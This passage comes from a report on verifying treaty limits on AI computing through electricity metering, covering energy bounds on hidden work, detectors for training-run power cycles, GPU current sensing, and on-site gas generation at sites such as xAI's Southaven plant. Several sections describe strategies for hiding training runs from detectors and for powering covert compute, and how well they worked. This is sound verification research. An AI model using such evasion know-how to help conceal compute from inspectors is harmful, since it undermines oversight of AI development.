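The least revealing option is a meter that reports only whether the site stayed below an agreed limit and stores the signed readings under seal in case of a dispute. This might be acceptable for a military or intelligence data center, since Scher and colleagues' draft already allows sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. But a site with a 1,000 MW limit would produce the same report at 300 MW as at 950 MW, so the inspecting side couldn't use it to check the number of chips. The inspecting side would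 also have to trust the host not to destroy the stored readings, and Iran's example makes that trust hard to justify.

In the United States, private companies own most of these sites, and the government would need legal authority to require the meters. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies as a precedent. They also note that federal regulators station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A sealed meter at the edge of a site is much less intrusive than resident inspectors, but its data would go to a foreign government.

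## What metered power shows about the computing inside

An hourly reading from a treaty meter shows how much electricity a site used. The inspecting side also wants to know how much computing the chips did and whether any of it was training. Four papers from autumn 2026 tested how far power readings can answer those questions. Their evidence comes from single GPUs and simulations, not from a working data center. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne led three of the four.

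### An upper limit on undeclared computing

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived a formula for how much extra computing a host's chips could have done without using more energy than its declared work can explain, and filled it in with measurements from one NVIDIA A100, a GPU one generation older than the H100. The formula applies when inspectors have confirmed by other means that the declared work ran.

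The difficulty is that a chip doesn't use a fixed amount of energy per operation. On the A100, a 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. A power meter doesn't reveal those numbers, so inspectors have to accept any total up to the expensive end of the range. If the declared work actually ran at the cheap end, the difference could have powered something else. The chip's idle power adds another 41 watts of uncertainty. Dividing all of this unexplained energy by the least that an extra operation can cost, 0.51 picojoules, gives a limit on hidden work:

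hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) / lowest cost per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, at no more than the chip's peak speed. The upper bound is the smaller of these two limits.

More declared work raises the energy limit on hidden work, because there is more energy to be unsure about, but it lowers the time limit. The two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, which is the worst case for inspectors. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 42 percent is 131 trillion. These use between 144 and 287 watts, a range of 143 watts, and uncertainty about idle power raises the unexplained power to 184 watts. The operations that use the least energy are 8-bit ones, at 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power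 about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The time limit is the same, because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and twice the free 58 percent is 1.16.

In the worst case, then, the energy total can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed openly in 16-bit format. The bound on hidden operations is lower if the host declares much more or much less work. It falls to zero when declared work fills the chip and to about 0.26 when the host declares none. All of that 0.26 comes from uncertainty about idle power, and most of that uncertainty would disappear if the host had to switch the chips off.

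The bound is somewhat loose because it assumes the worst value for every unknown at once and uses the chip's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, it would be 0.91 instead of 1.16. When they tried to hide work on a real A100, the most that passed the energy check was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The formula gives 0.72 for the same amount of declared work, about 1.8 times what they managed to hide. The true worst case for an A100 probably lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a lot of undeclared computing.

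Inspectors can lower the bound by learning more about the work, and the gains add up.

| What the inspectors know, added row by row | Upper bound, as a share of chip capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it on their own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two language-model workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
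| The chip was loaded throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 |

Only the first row is realistic today. Rerunning the work lowers the bound below about 1 only if inspectors also know the clock speed the host's chip ran at, and Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can establish that yet. The 0.34 also assumes the two sides' chips use nearly the same energy for the same work, and it rises to about 0.54 if they differ as much as chips from different vendors might. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would run.

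Even a bound of 0.059 would be too high to enforce a limit on individual training runs. At a 1 GW site with 550,000 H100s, it would correspond to about 32,000 chips. At 50 percent utilization and the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit peak, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in roughly 17 hours. This is only an illustration, because the paper gives no bound for a whole facility, where the host could choose how to spread the declared work over its chips. The real bound is probably wider, because the researchers couldn't control the A100's clock speed and read its energy use from a counter on the chip, whereas a meter outside the chip would also pick up cooling and power conversion losses.

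### Why training leaves a cycle of about one per second

The formula uses total energy and ignores how power changes from moment to moment. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data at high power, then exchanges results with the others at lower power. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so their power rises and falls together, typically about once a second.

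According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the substation and the grid connection receive the same synchronized load swing as the server racks. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, more than a third of the roughly 180 MW such a site would draw. Chips that answer users' queries don't normally produce a regular cycle, because the servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

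Real grid data contain some evidence of such cycles. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, describes a year of Dominion measurements that contained a cycle repeating about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz). Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but later analysis attributed it to data center workloads. This confirms that computing can leave a regular pattern in transmission data, but not that the computing was training.

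### Detecting the cycle in simulated data

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for the repeating power cycle of a training run. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search at one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The detector splits a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second in each, and looks for a strong frequency that shifts only gradually from one piece to the next.

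A detector for AI training was tested on simulated facilities in which one large job used 90 percent of the AI computing power and several small training jobs used the rest. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows, it flagged every training window when the timing of the job's power cycle was steady and 96 percent when the timing varied the most. A standard test for a fixed frequency flagged 98 percent when the timing was steady but 23 percent when it varied moderately.

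The meter has to read at least twice a second and average each reading over half a second or less. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32 percent, even at 20 readings a second, because each average covered about one whole cycle and the high and low phases canceled out. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter had no filter to remove faster changes. With such a filter, a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

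An operator who wants to hide training can try to disturb the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight strategies at 46 settings, and the detector still flagged at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of them. The strongest strategy they found hid 73 percent of five-minute windows. Because training runs last much longer than that, the researchers simulated 200 such runs for a full day each and combined the evidence from successive windows, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. This caught 44 percent of the runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching longer would have caught few of the others, since the evidence didn't build up over time for 25 of the 200 runs.

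Hiding a training run also took more computing. With the strongest strategy, the operator needed 93 percent more to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. Another strategy needed 267 percent more, and the day-long test detected all of those runs within six hours. If hiding adds a similar share of computing for large models, a cheater would need nearly twice as much, which would make the run harder to hide from other checks. But the researchers used a model with 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and an operator might find an untested strategy that needs less computing.

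All the detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements of GPU and data center power. The inference part is the researchers' own model, which they haven't checked against real power records. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. They plan to measure a real cluster from outside but don't yet have the hardware.

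The detector also finds any regular cycle in the right range, whatever causes it. The researchers simulated five loads that weren't training, including a non-AI program with a similar rhythm and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. They tried three methods of telling these loads from training, and each labeled at least 97 percent of the records as training. On a real A100, the chip's own power control produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times per second whenever the load varied. The cycle in Dominion's data falls in the same range, although the control cycles of many separate chips should mostly cancel out across a site.

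Other equipment could also be mistaken for AI training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that chillers and pumps can vary a site's load at 0.1 to 1 cycle per second, and that a May 2026 NERC alert listed both AI training and electric arc furnaces as likely sources of such oscillations. Inspectors at a declared site could easily rule out a furnace, but they would have more trouble ruling out legitimate inference or training that the agreement allows. A detected cycle doesn't reveal the size of a training run, and total energy is a weak indicator of its size.

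Grid rules may also weaken the cycle. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits such swings at a facility's connection point to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla. A 66.7 MW swing would have to shrink by about 85 percent to comply. In the simulations, removing half of the signal lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90 percent or more near one cycle per second reduced it to between 45 and 63 percent. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring on the chips' side of any smoothing equipment.

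### Readings from a single GPU

Sensors closer to the chips provide much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. Some traces covered the GPU running or training 17 openly available language models, and the rest covered 25 non-AI tasks, including sitting idle.

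Their software first classifies a trace as AI work or not, then classifies AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models new to it, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common category. The main sign of training was the brief, quieter moment when the chip updates the model. Accuracy was still 95 percent when the researchers kept only 38,000 readings a second.

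The researchers recorded another 680 traces with four evasion strategies, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a detector on each strategy after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the strategies, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for that strategy raised the rate to at least 98 percent, but the rule may do less well against a new strategy.

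These results apply to one GPU that ran a single task in a loop. The inference traces covered only prompt processing, not the writing of answers, and every training trace contained at least one complete model update. Later work suggests that the software may not transfer well to other recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of it to new recordings from an H200. One labeled every window of prompt processing as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one run of hidden training. The two studies used different sampling rates and models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

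Kimpson proposes checking for undeclared work instead of trying to recognize training. Inspectors would record the current while the GPU does the work its operator has declared, and software would then flag anything that looks different. The test used a single small model and 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was processing prompts, writing answers and sitting idle.

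The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training under five evasion strategies. Those recordings were made during the method's development. In a stricter test on a separate day of recordings, the software caught all 188 short training episodes hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about half an hour of that was inference, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

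The method depends heavily on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the software failed obviously, staying in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. In another test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but the ones used to teach the software what declared work looks like didn't. The software then raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. It can also miss training if the reference recordings contain some, so inspectors would have to be present when the operator makes them. They would also need several sessions, because software using references from a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

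An alarm shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared. The software raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that discarded every model update and so trained nothing. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation. A company that serves many models would have to provide recordings of all of them, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works with a long list of models.

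### Why billing data can't show these patterns

Utilities usually bill large customers on 15-minute or hourly readings. These are enough to calculate the upper bound on undeclared computing, which requires only total energy, but are much too infrequent for the other methods.

| Source of readings | How often | What it can show about the computing | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing meter | Every 15 or 60 minutes | Upper bound on the amount | Formula, with measurements of one A100 |
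| Grid operator's control system | Every few seconds | Large jobs starting or stopping, but no one-second cycle | Follows from the sampling rate |
| Fast facility meter | At least 2 a second | A cycle like that of training | Simulated data centers |
| Current sensor on one GPU | About 200,000 a second | Work that differs from the declaration | One H200 |
| Current sensor on one GPU | 38,000 to 10 million a second | Training, inference or non-AI work | One H200 |

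A 15-minute reading averages about 900 training cycles, so the high and low phases nearly cancel, leaving at most about 0.04 percent of the swing. For a 66.7 MW swing, that is around 24 kW, far below the error of any meter at a 180 MW site. An hourly reading would leave a quarter as much of the swing. No analysis can recover the cycle from these averages, even with many months of bills.

Frequent readings of a facility's power wouldn't require new technology, since the phasor measurement units in many substations already take readings far more often than the minimum rate in the simulations. Two readings a second would also produce only 63 million numbers a year.

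Sensors on individual GPUs would be much harder to deploy. At 200,000 readings a second, one sensor produces about 17 billion readings a day, and a 1 GW site could have 550,000 GPUs. Neither study tested using one sensor to monitor several GPUs at once. Inspectors would probably have to monitor a random sample of GPUs, and would miss training that ran only on unmonitored GPUs.

Reporting only hourly averages would reassure a host about secrecy, but it would also erase the training cycle from the data. One compromise is a sealed meter that takes frequent readings, runs the detector itself, and reports only the hourly average and whether it found a cycle. None of the four papers tested such a device.

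## On-site generation and the load that grid records miss

A meter at the substation measures only electricity from the grid. Many new American data centers get some or all of their power from gas plants at or beside the site, mainly because their developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection. This electricity never passes the utility's revenue meter, so a site can draw hundreds of megawatts while grid records show much less, or nothing.

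### What each arrangement hides

An off-grid site has no working connection to the grid, so its developer files no interconnection request, the utility sends no bill, and the site adds nothing to the flow on transmission lines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) describes an off-grid OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that will have 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines.

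Other developers run their own generators until the utility connects them, and then usually keep the generators as backup. The site may be in the connection queue at its full size, but the utility has nothing to bill until the connection is ready. Grid records can therefore list a data center as a future load while it is already running.

A data center can also share a site with a power plant that sells to the grid. In May 2026 the Texas utility commission approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. With both at full power, 339 MW would flow to the grid. If the data center drew 100 MW less, the flow would rise to 439 MW. An outsider can't work out the data center's use from this flow alone, because the plant's output also changes.

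Many sites combine grid power with power they generate themselves. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import only 250 MW. An interconnection request normally gives a fair upper limit on a site's size, but here it would be too low by a factor of four.

| Arrangement | Grid queue | Utility bills | Transmission data | Meter on the grid connection |
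| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-grid | No request | None | Nothing | No meter |
| Bridge, before connection | Often the full size | None | Nothing | No reading yet |
| Beside a plant that sells power | Often only the plant | Little or nothing | A smaller flow from the plant | Plant output minus the data center's draw |
| Mixed supply | Import limit | Imports only | Imports only | The data center's draw minus its own generation |

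Developers and journalists use "off-grid", "behind-the-meter" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably, so the label on a project doesn't settle which row it belongs in.

### How much is running

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 2 GW of gas generation operating at data centers worldwide in March 2026 and about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 percent of the 115 projects were in the United States. *Bypassing the Grid*, published in February 2026 by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center and power projects, lists 46 American data centers that planned to generate their own power. Their combined 56 GW was about 30 percent of all planned data center capacity in the country.

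The energy data company Enverus expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand in the United States from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the capacity it expects developers to add (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

The 30 and 36 percent figures are shares of very different totals. Cleanview's figures imply about 187 GW of planned data centers, whereas Enverus's imply about 62 GW actually added by 2030.

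Announced gas capacity also far exceeds operating capacity. By October, Cleanview had counted more than 115 GW of announced gas plants, with 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW (about 4 percent of the announced capacity) operating, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

Holbrook and colleagues give a lower figure for what is running, about 3 GW by the end of 2026, but they count IT power, while Cleanview counts generators. Off-grid sites need spare generators, and Enverus assumes 31.6 GW of generation for 25.5 GW of industrial demand, a ratio of 1.24. At that ratio, Cleanview's 4.9 GW of generators can serve about 4 GW of facility power, or 3.3 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, which roughly agrees with Holbrook and colleagues' figure. The 4 GW of facility power would be enough for about 2.2 million H100s.

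Cleanview's earlier forecast was too low. In June, its *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted 2 GW at four data centers and forecast 3 GW by the end of the year and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. By October, operating capacity had reached 4.9 GW, almost the bottom of the 2027 range. Part of the jump may come from a change in method. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, which introduced its new tracker, says operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, but 4.9 GW is well over twice the 2 GW counted then.

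The sources disagree most about future on-site generation. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, more than twice the generation that Enverus expects by 2030. Some of that equipment will arrive after 2030, and some projects will fail. Outsiders can't settle the question because SemiAnalysis (which published Holbrook and colleagues' report), Cleanview, Enverus and BloombergNEF all sell the detailed data behind their totals rather than publishing it, though a government could buy it.

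An announcement alone is poor evidence that a site exists. Fermi America's website described its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, and Cleanview reported in June that the company had no tenant.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, was an early user of on-site power, and its use is unusually well documented. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said the turbines had no permits. xAI later removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

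The Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and the company put its power plant across the border in Southaven. Mississippi regulators were therefore responsible for air permitting, instead of the Tennessee county that had permitted the earlier turbines. They accepted that turbines on trailers were temporary and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. An inspector who searched only Tennessee's records would have missed the plant, and Mississippi's records would at first have contained no air permit for it.

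Outsiders found the turbines anyway. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven in January 2026 and saw more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency reiterated that such turbines need permits. The NAACP's lawsuit alleges that xAI installed turbines between August and December 2025 and that at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, were on the site by April 7, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. In June, Cleanview's satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across the company's two sites, and Cleanview put their total capacity at 1.5 GW. By October the Southaven count had reached 69, according to Mississippi Today's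 *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

Counting turbines gives only a rough estimate of capacity. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit average about 18 MW each, but the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi has permitted average about 29 MW, so 40 turbines could total 730 MW or 1,200 MW. A thermal image shows whether a turbine is running, but not how much power it is producing.

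The dispute over permits continues. The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case to have it dismissed, citing national security. Judge Debra Brown denied the government's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30, when she also held that the turbines don't qualify as mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not decided whether the company broke the law. Mississippi's regulator responded that the order doesn't bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

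The company plans to replace the temporary turbines with the 41 permanent ones, which will form a 1.2 GW plant. The state's Permit Board approved the plant's permit in March and upheld it after a hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Fully removing the temporary turbines will take until about July 2027 (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

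### Vantage's plant in Virginia

Vantage Data Centers built a smaller plant in Virginia with much less publicity. The local utility had told Vantage that a connection would take many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines. Cleanview reports that they have supplied all of the data center's power since September 2025. Turbines of this model produce roughly 16 MW each, or about 130 MW in total.

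At an average draw of 100 MW, the site would use almost 0.9 TWh a year. That is about 4 percent of the 21.4 TWh that the Harvard-led team estimated for 142 large Virginia data centers, and none of it would appear in the utility's sales. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually. The utility's sales would then jump by the site's whole load even if the company had installed no new chips, and an analyst who mistook the increase for a new data center would date the site years too late.

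### Permits, forms and pipelines

Generators that bypass the grid still appear in other records, and the most detailed of these is usually the air permit. In November 2026 Texas permitted 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity for the Shackelford County campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The campus's previous permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 2,150 MW of IT power for the new permit and 590 MW for the old one, while Holbrook and colleagues put the campus at 1,400 MW. The old permit covered only part of the need, and the new one probably includes many spare engines.

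A permit can also limit how much a plant generates over a year. Regulators first calculate the pollution a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. If that exceeds 250 tons of any one pollutant, a gas plant generally faces a long federal review, so some developers accept a lower cap on emissions. At Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, one of two proposed plants could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer agreed to a cap of 245 tons. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, an emission rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an illustration, that cap allows 2.2 TWh a year, an average of about 254 MW. If the emission rate is right, an inspector could use such a cap as an upper limit on the energy the plant generates.

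The Jupiter developer later withdrew those applications and proposed fuel cells, which generate electricity without a flame and would emit only about 37 tons a year. Lower emissions make permits easier to get, and a permit that is easy to get is weak evidence of actual power use. Texas, for example, authorized a 560 MW fuel cell plant in less than four weeks for a $900 fee.

The Environmental Protection Agency publishes hourly fuel use and output for most large fossil-fuel power plants. These records would be excellent evidence of actual use, but they may not cover a data center's on-site generators, because the reporting rules mainly apply to generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. The Texas campus's engines are about 4 MW each, and a company that burns gas for its own servers may not be selling electricity.

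EIA's generator data have a similar gap. Form 860 collects the size, type and status of each generator every year, and Form 923 collects fuel use and generation. Both cover plants of 1 MW or more, but only if the plant or the site it serves can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. A mixed-supply site should therefore report its generators, but a fully off-grid site, which is already missing from grid records, need not. The annual data center survey that EIA proposed in November could fill the gap if it covers on-site generation, as the agency's pilots did.

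Texas Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to tell ERCOT whether their backup generators could cover at least half their demand, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, though off-grid sites generally have no dealings with ERCOT.

Gas delivery records can be closer to real time. Interstate pipelines must post the gas scheduled for each delivery point every day on public websites. If a plant has its own delivery point, anyone can estimate its daily output. Pipelines that stay within one state generally don't have to post this data. FERC tried to extend the requirement to large in-state pipelines in 2008, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2011.

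This gap is widest in Texas, which has more planned on-site capacity than any other state. Apart from federal permits for water crossings, a developer there needs only the approval of the state's Railroad Commission to build an in-state pipeline, and several are building them. Some sites receive compressed gas by truck while they wait for a pipeline.

Gas contracts are still useful when disclosed. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW, but its gas contract is for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW. The contract is the better guide to what the developer will run in the near term.

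Equipment orders are harder to tie to a site. Cleanview found specific deals for about two-thirds of the sites in its February report. But some buyers reserve turbines before they have a site, and turbines from failed projects are now resold. Tracking generators the way Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips also looks impractical. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders, up from 12 a year earlier, and the same machines serve hospitals, factories and ships.

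### The energy balance of a site

Inspectors can combine the sources of power at a site in one equation:

facility power = grid imports − grid exports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

If a data center draws 300 MW and generates 200 MW of it on site from gas, its grid meter reads 100 MW. At 55,000 H100s per 100 MW of capacity, an inspector who relied on that meter alone would expect 55,000 chips, but the site could hold 165,000.

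The missing 200 MW shows up in the plant's gas use. The plant generates 4.8 million kWh a day. If it burns 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kWh (its heat rate), it needs 43.2 billion Btu a day. A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant burns about 42 million cubic feet a day. As a check, the Nexus Hubbard figures imply a heat rate of about 8,600 Btu per kWh.

Reversing the calculation is less precise, because different generators need different amounts of fuel to produce the same power. The table shows how much power 42 million cubic feet a day could generate at typical heat rates.

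| Generator | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Output | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel cells or efficient combined-cycle turbines | 6,500 | 277 MW | 152,000 |
| Modern gas engines | 8,500 | 212 MW | 116,000 |
| The example above | 9,000 | 200 MW | 110,000 |
| Less efficient simple turbines | 10,500 | 171 MW | 94,000 |

An inspector who doesn't know which generators a site uses could misjudge its chip count by almost 60,000. A permit or satellite image that identifies the generators would remove most of that uncertainty, though their efficiency also varies with weather and load.

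Generating power on site also increases the heat a data center releases. At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh, only about 38 percent of the fuel's energy becomes electricity, and the chips turn that into heat as well. The 300 MW site in the example would release about 630 MW of heat, more than twice as much as if it ran entirely on grid power. So the on-site generation that grid records miss makes the site easier to find with a thermal camera.

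### What an agreement would have to meter

The grid connection alone is plainly not enough. To complete the equation, inspectors would need treaty meters on:

- every line that crosses the site boundary, reading flows in both directions
- every generator, including the backup diesels
- every battery, for both charging and discharging
- every fuel supply, whether it arrives by pipe or by truck

The boundary has to include the generators wired to the data center, even when they are off-site. At Colossus 2 it would include a plant in another state, and Troutman Pepper Locke notes that generators on a nearby property can supply an off-grid data center over private lines.

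Batteries have little effect on a day's total energy use, since they return only slightly less energy than they take in, but they can hide peaks. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries at Colossus 1, partly because the chips' draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Batteries of that size could keep a 150 MW peak off the grid meter for as long as their charge lasted.

Metering each generator separately could take many meters. The 620 engines in Shackelford County would need 1,240 if each side owned one per engine. The earlier estimate for the supply lines of every data center in the world above 10 MW was 2,700 to 10,600 meters. Inspectors could use fewer by metering the cables that collect power from groups of engines, as long as they checked that nothing drew power between the engines and the meter.

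A simpler method is to meter the cables that feed the data center's buildings, which carry all the power the site draws, whatever its source. Meters at the power sources would provide a check. At a 300 MW site, the two totals should agree to within a few megawatts after allowing for losses, and a larger gap would mean inspectors had missed a generator or a load.

Neither total would include a hidden hall with its own hidden generator, because that power would not pass through a meter. Measuring fuel could reveal it. If the declared generators produced only 150 MW while the site burned 42 million cubic feet of gas a day, the heat rate would be 12,000 Btu per kWh, worse than any in the table, and inspectors would ask where the rest of the gas went.

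The check fails for small violations. A hidden hall with 5,000 H100s needs about 9 MW, or 1.9 million cubic feet of gas a day. That is under 5 percent of the example site's use, so ordinary changes in efficiency could hide it. Trucks could also deliver the gas. If a trailer holds about 400,000 cubic feet, the hall would need five a day, while the full 200 MW plant would need more than 100. So inspectors would still have to walk the site and watch its gates.

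### Covert generation

All of this applies to declared sites. A government that wanted to break an agreement at an undeclared site could also control most of the paper evidence, since it issues the permits, collects the forms and often owns the pipelines.

Scher and Thiergart think that such a government could probably power a forbidden training run in secret. The 100,000 H100s in their example need about 180 MW, and they point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an output from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A reactor needs no pipeline and has no smokestack. They write that secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run would be "non-trivial" but "seems feasible".

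Naval reactors are compact, but they are a weak example of covert supply. Few countries have them, and most of their steam drives propellers, so a government would have to convert a ship or build a new plant. Rival navies also watch nuclear vessels closely. A reactor supplying 180 MW of electricity and the chips it powers would together release roughly 600 MW of heat, which the sea or a large river would have to absorb.

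The argument is stronger for ordinary engines. Scher and Thiergart's scenario splits the 100,000 chips among 20 sites. Each site would need 9 MW, which would take only three engines of the kind Texas has permitted for OpenAI's campus. Many factories already have generators that large. Data centers that run on them would also be missing from the utility records that Koopmanschap and Barten's version of power monitoring relies on.

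Evidence from the United States is mixed on whether on-site generation can go unnoticed. xAI allegedly installed 495 MW of turbines in under five months, but journalists and researchers could see them from the air, and neighbors complained about them. Cleanview reports that one of the largest on-site plants in the country began operating with almost no media coverage, although Cleanview has satellite images of it.

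For a government whose rivals have good satellites, hiding twenty small plants looks much less risky than hiding a single plant of several hundred megawatts. The best remaining clue might be a factory that burns more gas without making more goods, but a foreign inspector would need fuel and production records that the host government controls.

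## What can be known about power use in China

In China, the government that would sign an agreement on AI also owns the companies that read the electricity meters. State Grid runs the network in most of the country, but two other companies supply some important AI sites, so an inspector with only State Grid's records would miss them. China Southern Power Grid serves the far south, including Guizhou province, where Huawei has a large data center in the Gui'an New Area. Inner Mongolia Power, which the regional government owns, serves the west of Inner Mongolia, including Huawei's campus at Horinger.

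None of the three companies publishes readings for individual customers, so outsiders have to work with national statistics, local figures that officials choose to release, and scattered project paperwork.

### The monthly national figures

The National Energy Administration (国家能源局) publishes China's electricity consumption, including a line for internet data services, about three weeks after each month ends. According to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October, 34.7 percent more than a year earlier. That is an average draw of 13.3 GW. The total for the first ten months was 89.2 TWh, or 1 percent of national consumption.

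China publishes more about data center power use than the United States does. Aldern notes that no U.S. federal system tracks it, and EIA's proposed annual survey hasn't begun.

The Chinese series is still too coarse to show a single site. The NEA rounds to the nearest 0.1 TWh, and a data center drawing 100 MW throughout October would use 0.074 TWh. The China Electricity Council, the industry association, sometimes gives journalists finer numbers. *互联网数据服务业用电同比增超四成* (朱, 2026) reported the council's figures of 9.05 TWh for May and 40.28 TWh for January to May.

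Outsiders can check little beyond whether the releases agree with one another. For example, 国家能源局's *2026年1-9月全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (2026) gave 79.3 TWh for the first nine months, which matches the later total once October's figure is added.

The category is also narrow. In China's industry classification, internet data services are one part of "internet and related services", which belongs to a sector that includes telecommunications and software. Reuters' *China's electricity use hits record in 2025, surpasses 10 trillion kWh* (2026) reported that electricity use by internet and related services grew more than 30 percent in the first 11 months of 2025. But S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gave 17 percent for IT-related industries as a whole over the full year.

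### Why estimates of the total disagree

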